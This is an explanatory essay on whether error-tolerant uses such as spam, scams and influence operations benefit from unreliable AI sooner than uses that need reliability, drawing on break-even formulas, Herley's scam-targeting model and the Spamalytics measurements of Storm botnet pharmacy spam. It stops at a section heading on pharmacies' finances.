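# Does AI help fraud, spam and influence operations faster than it helps uses that need reliability?

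## The argument and its terms

A chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong can be a good tool for writing scam messages and a bad one for deciding customer refunds. If it garbles a hundred of a thousand scam messages, the sender loses almost nothing, because most of the thousand would have gone unanswered anyway. But a shop that used it to decide a thousand refunds would wrongly pay or refuse about a hundred of them. The shop could have a clerk check every decision first, but the clerk's wages may cancel out the savings from using the chatbot.

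Several writers have concluded from contrasts like this that unreliable AI helps deceivers sooner, and more, than it helps people who need correct answers. Their argument is about fraud, spam and *influence operations* (covert, coordinated attempts to change what a public believes or does). It does not apply to attacks that need precision, such as weapons work, because a single wrong step can ruin an expensive attempt.

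The argument depends on how much a failure harms the person running the AI system. *Error tolerance* is the highest failure rate at which a use is still worthwhile to that person, and *break-even accuracy* is the corresponding lowest success rate. *Checking cost* is the time and money needed to find out whether an output is right before relying on it. The spammer never checks because its error tolerance is high, while the shop must check outputs or risk relying on wrong ones.

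### Why chatbots make confident errors

These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from a large body of text to write messages and hold conversations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that such a model will produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their proof relates writing statements to an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can be used to do this sorting, and the rate at which it generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it missorts. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that help them sort valid from invalid. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this initial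 training.

Later training should teach the model to answer "I don't know", but it does so only partly. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to measure progress. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

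*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a widely used model that runs on people's own devices, found that the model's confident errors were indistinguishable on the surface from its confident correct answers. The only internal check that worked was to ask the same question many times and compare the results, which multiplies the computation needed for each answer. The audit covered only one model, and a small literature points the other way. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models can judge their own certainty reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, though practical tasks such as refund requests seldom take those forms.

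"Wrong one time in ten" is also ambiguous in a way that matters to the shop. *Reliability* is distinct from average success rate. It means how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, and how limited the harm is when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from aviation and nuclear engineering and divides it into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and bounded harm. One of its consistency scores is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. A refund bot that succeeds nine times in ten on every kind of case scores 0.64. A bot that always handles nine kinds of case correctly and always gets the tenth wrong has the same average accuracy but scores a perfect 1. The shop can use the second bot by sending the tenth kind of case to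 a clerk, while a spammer has little reason to care which bot he has.

### How the argument took shape

Early on, developers held nearly the opposite view, that unreliability protected the public. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes a disinformation bot that writes coherently 99% of the time. A human would still have to filter its output, which limits how far the operation can grow. The OpenAI researchers had also monitored forums where people discuss fraud and malware. They had seen no successful use of language models there since a burst of discussion in 2019, but thought better reliability could change that.

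In *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* (Scientific American, 2022), Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and persistent critic of LLMs, wrote that for propagandists the models' hallucinations and lapses "are not an obstacle, but a virtue". His example was Russia's "firehose of falsehood", a style of propaganda that aims to confuse people through volume, so contradictions between messages don't weaken it. As an example of a use that needs reliability, the essay describes Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which had just banned ChatGPT's answers because too few of them were correct.

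Marcus also wrote that Russian troll farms spent over a million dollars a month around the 2016 US election, while a custom-trained model could be bought outright for under $500,000. He concluded that the bots "reduce the cost of generating disinformation to zero". In another version of the essay, in Communications of the ACM, he wrote more cautiously that they are on a path to doing so. Even this weaker claim applies only to the cost of producing text. A troll farm also has to pay for accounts and for people to run them, so the two figures cover different things.

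Schneier and Raghavan (2023) applied the argument to fraud that April, in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. A scam, they observed, is limited by the labour of talking people into paying, not by the number of replies to the first email. The scammer therefore wants to avoid an *attacker's false positive*, a target who takes up effort and yields nothing. Such targets are common where *victim density*, the share of a population from whom a given attack would extract money, is low. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that this is why "Nigerian prince" emails are so absurd, since the absurdity drives away everyone but the most gullible. Schneier and Raghavan reasoned that a scammer with an LLM to do the talking could try subtler approaches on many more people. Confident invention is a problem in most practical uses, they wrote, but in a scam it is "not a bug but a feature", since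 the bot can go along with whatever the target types.

These essays contain two ideas that are worth separating: a deceiver can tolerate failed attempts, and a false statement is not itself a failure for him. A refund bot that invents a returns policy has made an error, but a romance scammer's bot is supposed to invent details such as a childhood in Ohio. An error rate of one in ten measured in a shop therefore doesn't apply to a scam. The scammer needs to know how often the bot fails to persuade, which tests of factual accuracy don't measure.

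In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), a column for the magazine Locus, the science-fiction writer and technology critic Cory Doctorow asked whether AI's paying customers could ever cover the cost of running large models. In a blog post of the same title, he placed uses on a grid with two axes: how much customers will pay and how perfect the product has to be. The low-value uses that tolerate errors include filler text aimed at search engines, for which spam farms pay $500 a month, and pictures of game characters, for which teenagers pay $10 a month. An app that describes the world to blind people falls in between, because a mistake about the colour of a shirt is harmless but a mistake about traffic is not. Self-driving cars and the reading of X-rays have high value but low tolerance for error. In such uses, the cost of checking the AI's work can cancel out the savings. Cruise, a robot-taxi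 firm, employed one and a half people to supervise each car in place of one driver.

Doctorow did not infer a boom in misuse from this, because he thought the uses that tolerate errors earn too little to keep the big models running. If the valuable uses fail, spam farms also lose access to those models and have to use small ones that run on ordinary computers.

Later versions of the argument changed the grid or the mechanism. Abrahams (2024), who works for the fraud-prevention company Forter and so has a commercial interest in the subject, argued that fraud is unusual in being both lucrative and tolerant of errors. Doctorow, in his column, could not think of any example in that corner of the grid. *Adversarial Communication*, a blog essay by the software developer Glyph (2026), emphasized the work of checking outputs. An honest user cannot predict which outputs will be wrong and so has to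 check all of them, while a spammer leaves the checking to the recipient. Glyph gave the hypothetical example of an LLM that pays for itself by raising a spammer's *conversion rate*, the share of messages that end in a sale or a payment, from 1% to 5%.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of this writing conflates three claims. The threshold claim is that misuse becomes workable at a lower accuracy than uses that need reliability. The growth claim is that misuse therefore grows faster. The advantage claim is that attackers therefore gain a *structural offence advantage*, meaning a lasting advantage over defenders that comes from the nature of their tasks.

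The threshold claim is the best supported of the three, though it is about tasks, not criminals. Plenty of lawful work also tolerates errors. In *Where AI Provides Value* (2025), Schneier and Nathan Sanders give the example of advertising, where a merely adequate AI wins because it can work in millions of places at once. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found AI in use mainly in schemes that already had tiny returns and very low success rates, such as mass-produced blogs and e-books, as the threshold claim would predict. But plenty of criminal work needs accuracy. Forum members who wanted working code had the same trouble as everybody else and needed enough skill to catch the mistakes. One of them observed that "every program apart from a chatbot output,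 needs to have correct code". Even in conversation, another member warned, romance-scam bots give themselves away when someone asks a complicated question. Testing the claim properly would require comparing break-even accuracies, using records of what scams cost and earn and trials in which an AI does a scammer's work.

The growth claim can fail even if the threshold claim is true. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model is worth using for writing scams at 50% accuracy, but for handling a shop's refunds only at 99%. A model with 80% accuracy is then useful only to the scammer. Once models pass 99%, the shop has as much reason to adopt them as the scammer does, and he loses his head start. Improvements in accuracy before that point can also help the scammer. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicts that more reliable models will let less skilled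 propagandists work with less human supervision.

The growth claim also assumes that a shortage of passable text was holding fraud back. Every scam needs a *cash-out*, a way of turning deception into money the criminal can keep, through banks, card processors, cryptocurrency or recruited account holders. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about banking, discusses this at length in *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Complex Systems. He and his guest agree that LLMs cut the cost of an elaborate con. But banks employ large teams to spot illegal transfers, which pushes scammers towards gift cards and cryptocurrency.

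Discussion among fraudsters fits McKenzie's picture. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched nine fraud communities on Dread, a darknet forum, for mentions of AI between 2018 and January 2026. They found 1,102, of which 682 were in the hacking community and only eight in the bank fraud and laundering communities combined. Those two communities are small, but the gap remains after adjusting for size, with AI terms appearing in about 1% of the hacking content and 0.05% or less of the content in the other two. Mentions are a crude measure of use, and launderers may have good reasons not to discuss their tools. Hughes and colleagues, using a much larger collection, likewise found little disruption beyond the low-return schemes, where members complained of saturated markets and warier victims. They add that the more professional fraud operations are largely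 not visible on such forums. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because those operations probably make the most money.

Testing the growth claim requires comparing the trend in misuse with the trend in uses that need reliability over the same years. A rise in fraud alone would not confirm the claim. It also would not show that error tolerance was the cause, because scammers also benefit when AI output is good, as with fluent translations and convincing cloned voices.

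The advantage claim is the most ambitious, and the early writers split over it. Marcus came close to asserting it when he wrote that LLMs are great at generating misinformation and poor at fighting it, because they cannot verify what is true. Schneier and Raghavan expected the situation to be bad for a while and then improve, writing that "Defense can and will catch up". Three years later, Schneier was less sure. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) report that the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld reopened to submissions after finding what it considers an adequate way to separate human stories from machine-written ones, but they add that nobody knows how long it will work.

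Marcus's reason is weaker than it looks, at least for fraud. A bank can hold back a payment to a suspicious account without establishing whether the message behind it was true. It does have to worry about *false alarms*, which are legitimate messages, accounts or payments that a defence wrongly flags or blocks. Defenders therefore have their own error tolerance, which may be narrow. The relevant evidence is how much an attack costs and earns after defenders have adapted to it. If scammers send ten times as many messages, and filters and banks stop all the extra ones, misuse has grown but the attackers earn no more.

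## How much error a user and an attacker can each afford

### Break-even accuracy

Suppose a shop is considering a chatbot for its refund decisions. Each correct decision gains the shop an amount *B*, which here is the clerk's time it saves. Each wrong decision loses an amount *L*, through money paid out by mistake or customers driven away. Running the model costs *c* per decision, right or wrong. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, the shop's average profit per decision is

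*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

and this is above zero when

*p* > (*L* + *c*) / (*B* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. For an invented task in which *B* is $5, *L* is $100 and *c* is 5 cents, it is 100.05/105, or about 95%. One wrong decision cancels the gain from twenty right ones, so the chatbot has to be right more than twenty times for each mistake.

Pauker and Kassirer derived a well-known version of this rule for doctors who must decide on a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis, as *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If *L* replaces *H* and the running cost is zero, the two formulas are identical. Doctors can therefore give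 a nearly harmless drug on a weak suspicion, but they need to be confident of the diagnosis before giving a dangerous one.

If somebody else bears the loss, *L* drops out of the shop's calculation, and the break-even accuracy falls to *c*/*B*, which is 1% in the invented task. A spammer is in this position because the people who receive his garbled messages bear the nuisance. The shop could be in it too, if the customers it wrongly refuses complain but keep shopping there.

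The shop can also pay a clerk $1 (*v*) to check each decision. If the clerk catches every error and handles those cases by hand, a wrong output costs the shop only *c* + *v*. The break-even accuracy is then (*c* + *v*)/*B*, or 21%.

| Arrangement | Break-even accuracy | In the invented task | Profit per decision from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user bears the loss and checks nothing | (*L* + *c*)/(*B* + *L*) | 95% | −$5.55 |
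| The user checks every output | (*c* + *v*)/*B* | 21% | $3.45 |
| Somebody else bears the loss | *c*/*B* | 1% | $4.45 |

The same chatbot doing the same job is a very bad investment in the first row and a good one in the other two. The formulas depend on who bears the losses from errors and how much it costs to catch them, not on whether the purpose is good or bad. Fraudsters often bear little of the loss from their errors, and the same is true of any lawful business that can leave its customers to deal with the mistakes.

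The formulas also imply that making AI cheaper without making it more accurate helps people who don't pay for its errors much more than people who do. The spammer's threshold is *c*/*B*, so halving the running cost halves the success rate he needs. The shop that bears its own losses would still need 95% accuracy even if the chatbot cost nothing to run, so a lower price is worth almost nothing to it.

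### What errors and checks cost in practice

Realistic values of *L* vary widely. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) define the "price of error" as the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake, and suggest about $1 for a shop's search engine and over $100 for medical notes. With the $5 gain from the refund task and no checking, a system whose errors cost $1 each would need an accuracy of only about 18%.

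Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of an error in medical diagnosis from data on malpractice suits. They put the average payout at $500,000 and assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, one in 100,000 leads to a suit, and two thirds of suits follow a real error. These figures imply that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, so the average error costs $333. At that cost, a use with a $5 gain needs to be right about 98.5% of the time.

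But $333 is only what the error costs the doctor or the insurer. The patient bears most of the loss, and the calculation counts the patient's suffering only in the rare case that ends in a suit. A hospital that set its standards by expected lawsuits would accept a less accurate system than its patients would want. A regulator can change this by making the hospital pay for more of the harm, which raises *L* and therefore the accuracy the hospital needs.

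Running costs are small compared with figures like these. On difficult mathematics questions, Zellinger and Thomson found that slower, more expensive "reasoning" models were the better buy once a mistake cost more than one cent, if speed didn't matter. Most serious users should therefore pay for the best model they can get, though a spammer has less reason to.

Checking costs are harder to estimate, and the 21% in the invented task is optimistic because it assumes a perfect clerk. If the clerk catches only a share *s* of the errors, the threshold becomes ((1 − *s*)*L* + *c* + *v*)/(*B* + (1 − *s*)*L*). If the clerk misses one error in twenty, the threshold rises from 21% to about 60%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats checking as a matter of degree for this reason. A quick look catches the obvious errors, but catching the rest can mean redoing the calculation, consulting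 outside records or asking an expert, and each step may cost more than the last.

One way to save money is to check only the doubtful outputs. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested this on six kinds of document work from financial services with four models, aiming to keep errors in the final output below 1%. With a plain tool, a reviewer had to check everything, because nothing in the output showed which answers were doubtful. When Ahuja required the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence, checking 49% of the output was enough to meet the target in 17 of 20 set-ups.

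Whether halving the review saves money overall depends on *L*, the cost of each error. In the refund task, checking 49% of decisions instead of all of them saves 51 cents per decision, but it lets through errors in 1% of decisions, which at $100 each costs $1 per decision. The shop would do better to keep checking everything unless an error costs less than about $51. Selective checking suits work where mistakes are moderately expensive, which is a narrower range of work than one might expect from the 49% figure.

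If checking a chatbot's work costs nearly as much as doing the task without it, no level of accuracy makes the chatbot worth using. In the invented task this happens once *v* reaches $4.95, because even a perfect chatbot would then save nothing. Ahuja makes the same distinction between copying fields out of a document, where a tool saves money even if a person reviews all of its output, and work that depends on judgement, where it doesn't. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result will widen. Computing power and accumulated knowledge reduce the first, but the second depends on scarce experts and on how long it takes to learn whether an answer was right. The paper also points out that chatbots and image generators found customers early because people can judge their output at a glance. Those uses are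 mostly lawful, so low checking costs gave lawful uses an early advantage too.

### Attackers pay for errors too

Spam comes close to the ideal case of *c*/*B* with a tiny *c*. Most fraud does not, because somebody has to talk to the people who reply. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), built a model of this problem. Some people are "viable", meaning that they will yield money if the scammer attacks them, and the rest will only waste his time. The scammer can't tell for certain who is who. His expected return is

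*E* = (*d* · *tp* · *G* − (1 − *d*) · *fp* · *C*) · *N*

where

- *N* is the number of people in the population;
- *d* is the victim density, the share of them who are viable;
- *tp*, the true positive rate, is the share of viable people whom the scammer attacks;
- *fp*, the false positive rate, is the share of everyone else whom he attacks;
- *G* is his net gain from a viable person, after the cost of the attack;
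- *C* is the cost of attacking someone who yields nothing.

The first product inside the brackets is the money that victims bring in, and the second is the effort wasted on everyone else. A scammer who attacks the whole population has *tp* = *fp* = 1, and he makes a profit only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If one person in a hundred is viable, a successful attack has to gain more than 99 times what a failed one costs. This is the same threshold as the spammer's *c*/*B*, in different notation. *G* is the scammer's gain after paying *C*, so his gross takings per victim, which correspond to *B*, are *G* + *C*.

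In Herley's model, a scammer who can't afford to attack everyone scores each person on whatever he can observe and attacks those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off brings in more viable people, but also more who aren't viable. At the best cut-off, the last people added bring in exactly what they cost to attack, and the rate at which *tp* rises with *fp* equals ((1 − *d*)/*d*) · (*C*/*G*). When victims are rarer, this number is higher and the best cut-off is stricter.

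In Herley's example, *G* is nine times *C*, and the score ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of people are viable, the scammer should attack about 82% of them and 18% of everyone else, and about 8.2% of the population become victims. If only 1% are viable, he should attack 34% of them and 1.3% of everyone else, and 0.34% of the population become victims. A tenfold drop in the share of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold.

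The number of victims falls even faster at lower densities. Suppose the gain is 100 times the cost and one person in 100,000 is viable. The scammer should then pursue only 0.19% of the viable people, which yields about four victims in a population of 200 million. If density falls to one in a million, there are a tenth as many viable people and the share worth pursuing is roughly a hundred times smaller, so the number of victims falls about a thousandfold. This happens because non-viable people outnumber viable ones so heavily that only someone with an extreme score is worth a conversation, and very few viable people score that high. The exact factor depends on Herley's assumption that scores follow bell-shaped curves.

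The scammer could avoid this problem by getting better at identifying likely victims, but to do that he needs examples of people who paid. When victims are rare he has hardly any, which Herley calls a Catch-22.

Herley's answer to the question in his title is that an absurd email drives away doubters, which follows from the same arithmetic. The worst replies come from people who play along for weeks and back out before paying, so the email has to put them off at the start. On a website that catalogues such emails, Herley found that 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although a scammer can claim to be from anywhere. A more plausible story would bring in more replies from people who would eventually pay, but also many more from people who wouldn't, and Herley argues that the scammer would end up with less money.

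### What cheap conversation changes

Schneier and Raghavan predicted that chatbots would let scammers use subtler approaches and target more people, which in effect predicts that *C* will fall. Suppose a conversation costs a scammer $20 in labour and a viable person brings in $180 net, so *G*/*C* is 9. He has a list of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are viable. If he talked to all of them, he would earn $18,000 from the viable 100 and spend $198,000 on the other 9,900. To break even, he would need a density of 10% rather than the 1% he has.

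Now an LLM does the talking for 20 cents, a hundredth of the old cost. With *G* fixed at $180, the required density falls to 0.20/180.20, or about 0.11%. Talking to everyone now earns the same $18,000, costs $1,980 and leaves a profit of about $16,000. (If victims still hand over $200 gross, *G* rises slightly as *C* falls, and the required density is 0.10%.)

The cost of the conversation alone may fall by even more than a hundredfold. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten LLMs play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the seller offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. With four of the models, the seller's side of the conversations cost less than half a cent for each payment obtained. With the most expensive model, it cost about 13 cents. The fee was $70, or $35 up front for buyers who hesitated. At half a cent per conversation, a scammer would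 cover the cost of the conversations if one in 7,000 produced $35. The buyers were also LLMs, with instructions that made most of them easy to persuade, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people would pay.

Comparing the two costs for a scammer who attacks everyone exaggerates the change, because a sensible scammer would already have been selective. Using Herley's score to choose targets, a scammer without an LLM would have talked to about 160 of the 10,000 people, found 34 of the 100 victims and made about $3,500. Herley's curve implies that a scammer with an LLM would maximize profit by talking to about 6,300 people, finding about 98 victims and making around $16,500, though Herley did not calculate this himself.

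So the number of victims roughly triples while the number of conversations grows almost fortyfold. Nearly all of the extra conversations are with people who will never pay, but that no longer deters the scammer. Counting scam messages would therefore overestimate the growth in harm more than tenfold. The scammer also no longer needs an absurd email to put off doubters, because talking to them takes little effort. If the model is right, opening messages should become more plausible as well as more numerous.

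The effect is largest where victims are rarest. Herley shows that people are safer if their weaknesses differ. Suppose each of twenty scams works on a different twentieth of the 1% of people who are viable. At the old cost, the best strategy catches only 2% of the viable people instead of 34%. At a hundredth of the cost, it catches about 68% on the same curve. Cheap conversation thus removes most of the protection that comes from variety, and scams that were once too specialised become worthwhile.

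Cheap attempts also protect the scammer from bad luck. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each attempt costs $20. Herley calculates that a scammer with $10,000 to spend has about a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds his first victim. A beginner who does can't tell whether he was unlucky or misjudged the opportunity. At 20 cents an attempt, the same $10,000 buys 50,000 tries, and total failure is practically impossible. The scammer also gets enough successes to learn whom to target, which he can't do without first finding victims.

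### How far the model can be trusted

Herley's paper contains no data on how often different emails succeed. *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a post on the Cognition and Culture blog, calls this probably the paper's weakest point. The emails that fill inboxes may be the work of beginners who rarely succeed, while a few scammers with better stories make the money. The post also offers more ordinary explanations for the Nigerian setting. Early successes came from Nigerians, and their friends and relatives copied the method. Some victims travel to check that the business is real, so it helps to have accomplices nearby who can pose as officials. The post suggests testing whether many scammers who claim to be in Nigeria are really somewhere else. That would support Herley, because they would be going to the trouble of keeping up a story that only makes sense as a filter.

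Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant, disputed the model's description of the victims. He and his mother, an anthropologist, had spent seven years collecting and analysing these emails. In a post also titled *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, he wrote that the victims were mainly well-educated professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and bankers, who were confident of their ability to handle risk. He said some gave away money that other people had entrusted to them. On this view, the mention of Africa triggers a bias in certain capable people rather than filtering for the gullible.

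Both criticisms weaken Herley's explanation of the emails more than his equation. The equation is the same whether viable people are gullible or overconfident, as long as they are rare and hard to recognise. The condition for attacking everyone also doesn't depend on why scammers mention Nigeria. The missing data is a more serious problem, because the profit depends on *d* and *G*, and nobody can work out their values for a given scam from theory alone.

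Another weakness is that *G* and *d* may change. In the worked example *C* fell and everything else stayed fixed, but a scam that becomes profitable attracts other scammers. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing (stealing passwords and account details through fake messages) to fishing in open waters. No fisherman can keep others out, so boats keep arriving until the average catch is worth no more than the crew could earn elsewhere. By then there are fewer fish, and the whole fleet may catch less than a smaller fleet would have. Phishers likewise keep arriving while phishing pays better than their other options. Each theft also leaves less money to steal, and victims become more careful with what they have left.

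On this account, a cheaper method gives its inventors only a brief profit. Others adopt it, total effort rises, and the criminals as a group steal less than before. Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* quotes Herley's summary that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs". *Small World*, a paper on attackers who pursue the same finite population, similarly finds that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone, and that the shortfall is larger when victims are rare.

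The prediction that total theft will fall holds only if criminals are already overfishing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *x* units of criminal effort yield a sustainable take of *x*(10 − *x*). Newcomers arrive until the take per unit, 10 − *x*, equals the cost per unit. If the cost is 2, effort settles at 8 and the take is 16. Halving the cost to 1 raises effort to 9 and lowers the take to 9, as Herley and Florêncio predict. If the cost starts at 8 instead, effort settles at 2 and the take is again 16, but halving the cost to 4 raises effort to 6 and the take to 24.

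Mass phishing in 2008 may well have been past the peak. Cons that require weeks of conversation were probably well short of it, because the labour was too expensive for many people to attempt them. These are the scams that an LLM makes much cheaper. So the fishing argument is a good reason to doubt that individual scammers will stay rich, but a weaker reason to expect victims to lose less. In the worked example, the scammer who talks to everyone for 20 cents a head breaks even at about $20 per victim, so competition would have to cut his gain of $180 per victim by almost nine tenths before he stopped.

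### The costs that an LLM does not cut

Making it easier to converse with targets does not make it easier to take their money. Herley counts a target as a failure if the thief steals their bank password but can't move their money irreversibly. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, explain why this is common. American banks have to reimburse customers for unauthorised transfers, so they make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password. The thief therefore recruits a "mule", someone who receives the stolen money in an ordinary account and wires it on.

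In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 through a service such as Western Union. When the bank discovers the fraud, it reimburses the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who ends up $8,100 in debt. Most mules therefore handle only one transfer, and the supply of new mules limits the business. Florêncio and Herley quote a Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every transfer that mules could handle.

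Their analysis covers stolen passwords. Scams in which the victim makes the payment are harder to undo. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Senate investigation that found the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed such victims only 12% of the time in 2023. But the money still has to go to an account that a bank can freeze, so the scammer needs a supply of accounts.

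Cash-out affects both *G* and *C* in Herley's equation. A commission that the scammer pays only on success reduces *G*. Spending on accounts and mules that yield no money is part of *C*, and chatbots don't remove it. Suppose that of the original $20 per attempt, $18 was for talking and $2 was for everything else, such as banned accounts, phone numbers and mules who disappear. If talking became free, *C* would fall to $2 and the required density to 2/182, or 1.1%. The scammer's population has a density of 1%, so attacking everyone would still lose money. Cutting the cost of talking a hundredfold cuts *C* a hundredfold only if talking was almost the whole cost.

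A shortage of money mules can also limit the number of successful frauds, however little it costs to talk to victims. The scammer who went from 34 victims to 98 needs nearly three times as many transfers. If his mules can handle only 34, he gains nothing from the other 64 victims and would do better to use the LLM to find the 34 richest.

Some mistakes cost the attacker more than a wasted conversation, so his formula has to include *L* again, as the shop's does. Satyam and colleagues describe two ways a scammer can misjudge someone. If he drops a real victim out of suspicion, he loses one payment. If he trusts a decoy and gives out his payment details, he may lose a mule account and have to replace it, a risk that grows when defenders waste scammers' time on purpose. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one conversation in a thousand exposes an account worth $2,000. That adds $2 to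 the average cost of a conversation, ten times the LLM cost, and enough to make attacking everyone unprofitable again in the worked example.

The risk of arrest can also grow a little with each conversation. Herley assumes that this risk is negligible for internet attackers, which simplifies the arithmetic and may be roughly true of someone working from a country that doesn't prosecute. Where the risk is real, a scammer who holds forty times as many conversations leaves many more traces. A bot that gives away an identifying detail once in 10,000 conversations could be a serious danger to him, even though the shop would be very happy with that error rate.

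Scale also stops helping when there is only one worthwhile target. Suppose a criminal has one realistic chance to trick a company's finance director into sending $1 million. If he does the talking himself, he has a 20% chance of success, so the attempt is worth $200,000 on average. A clumsy message from a bot would alert the company and end the attempt. If we ignore the value of his time, the bot must therefore succeed at least 20% of the time to be worth using, however little it costs to run. In a mass scam, the same bot could be profitable with a success rate of one in a thousand.

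## What spam and fraud businesses earned and spent before chatbots

The failure rate a spammer can tolerate depends on what each message costs and what each sale brings in. Criminals rarely publish either figure, but researchers approximated both for one trade, the online sale of Viagra and other drugs without a prescription, using data from 2007 to 2010.

### Twenty-eight sales from 347 million emails

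In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues tried to measure how often spam leads to a sale. They reasoned that "the best way to measure spam is to be a spammer", but they did not want to send any, so they took over a small part of Storm, a large botnet (a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely). Most of Storm's infected machines sent spam, while others, called proxies, relayed orders to them from the operators' servers.

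The researchers ran eight proxies on isolated machines and let Storm use them. As Storm's instructions passed through, the researchers' software replaced links to the spammers' sites with links to harmless copies. People received the same spam they would have received anyway, but anyone who clicked landed on a copy of the pharmacy with a shopping cart. When a visitor pressed "Checkout", the site showed an error page and the researchers counted a sale. They collected no card details, so they could not tell whether the visitor would have paid.

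| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that Storm's machines tried to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the replica pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Visits that reached checkout | 28 | 0.000008% |

This is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. On CCIED's *Spamalytics* project page, the researchers round it to one in 12.5 million and caution against applying it to other campaigns.

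Mail servers turned away three quarters of the emails, often because the address didn't exist or the sending machine was on a blacklist. The researchers added their own addresses to Storm's delivery lists to see what happened to the rest. Gmail put about one message in 15,000 in the inbox, Yahoo one in 58,000 and Hotmail none. One email in 33,000 led to a visit. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, nearly half of the people who saw the email would have had to click on it. That is hard to believe, so most visitors probably had mailboxes with weak filters or none.

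Conversion also depended heavily on what the email asked people to do. Storm also sent fake greeting cards to get people to install the program that would add their computers to the botnet. The researchers replaced that program with a harmless one, and one card in 265,000 led somebody to run it. For an April Fool's version, the rate was one in 178,000. Both rates are far higher than the pharmacy's, presumably because people expected a greeting card to be free.

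An older case falls in the same range. ClickZ's *Spam Economics* describes how Howard Carmack, known as the Buffalo Spammer, sent 10 million emails for a herbal stimulant and made 36 sales, or one per 278,000 emails. He earned $10 a sale, $360 in all, and sent the emails from accounts he had opened with stolen credit cards.

So spam was already a viable business at failure rates far higher than any chatbot's. If half of Storm's emails had been gibberish, the researchers would have expected 14 sales instead of 28, and a slightly better blacklist could have reduced sales by as much. This supports the threshold claim, because it shows that a real business can operate when almost all its attempts fail. But spammers could already tolerate errors before chatbots, so error tolerance alone cannot explain any change that came with AI.

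### What those sales were worth

The 28 visitors had put $2,731.88 of goods in their carts, nearly all of it "male enhancement" products. That is a little more than $100 a day over 26 days. Kanich and colleagues estimated that their proxies had handled about 1.5% of Storm's machines. That would put the whole botnet's pharmacy sales at around $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was running. At the higher rate, a year of continuous spamming would bring in about $3.5 million.

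They called this extrapolation dangerous. If sales arrive independently, a count of 28 is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 19 to 41, so chance alone could put the annual figure anywhere from $2.3 million to $5 million. That range leaves out any error in the 1.5%, and it assumes that 26 days in spring 2008 were typical and that everybody who pressed "Checkout" would have paid.

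Spammers who rented out their botnets charged around $80 to send a million emails. At that price, the Storm campaign would have cost almost $28,000, ten times the value of its sales. The sender would have kept only part of the sales revenue, because pharmacies paid advertisers a commission that Kanich and colleagues put at about half. With a commission of about $50 per sale and a cost of 0.008 cents per email, the break-even rate *c*/*B* is 1.6 sales per million emails, about twenty times the rate Storm achieved.

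A spammer can therefore tolerate an enormous failure rate, but not an unlimited one. Anyone who rented Storm at the going rate to sell these pills would have lost nearly all their money. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves, since it went to much the same addresses as the greeting cards, which only the owners had reason to send. The owners' main expense would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers.

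### The pharmacies' own books

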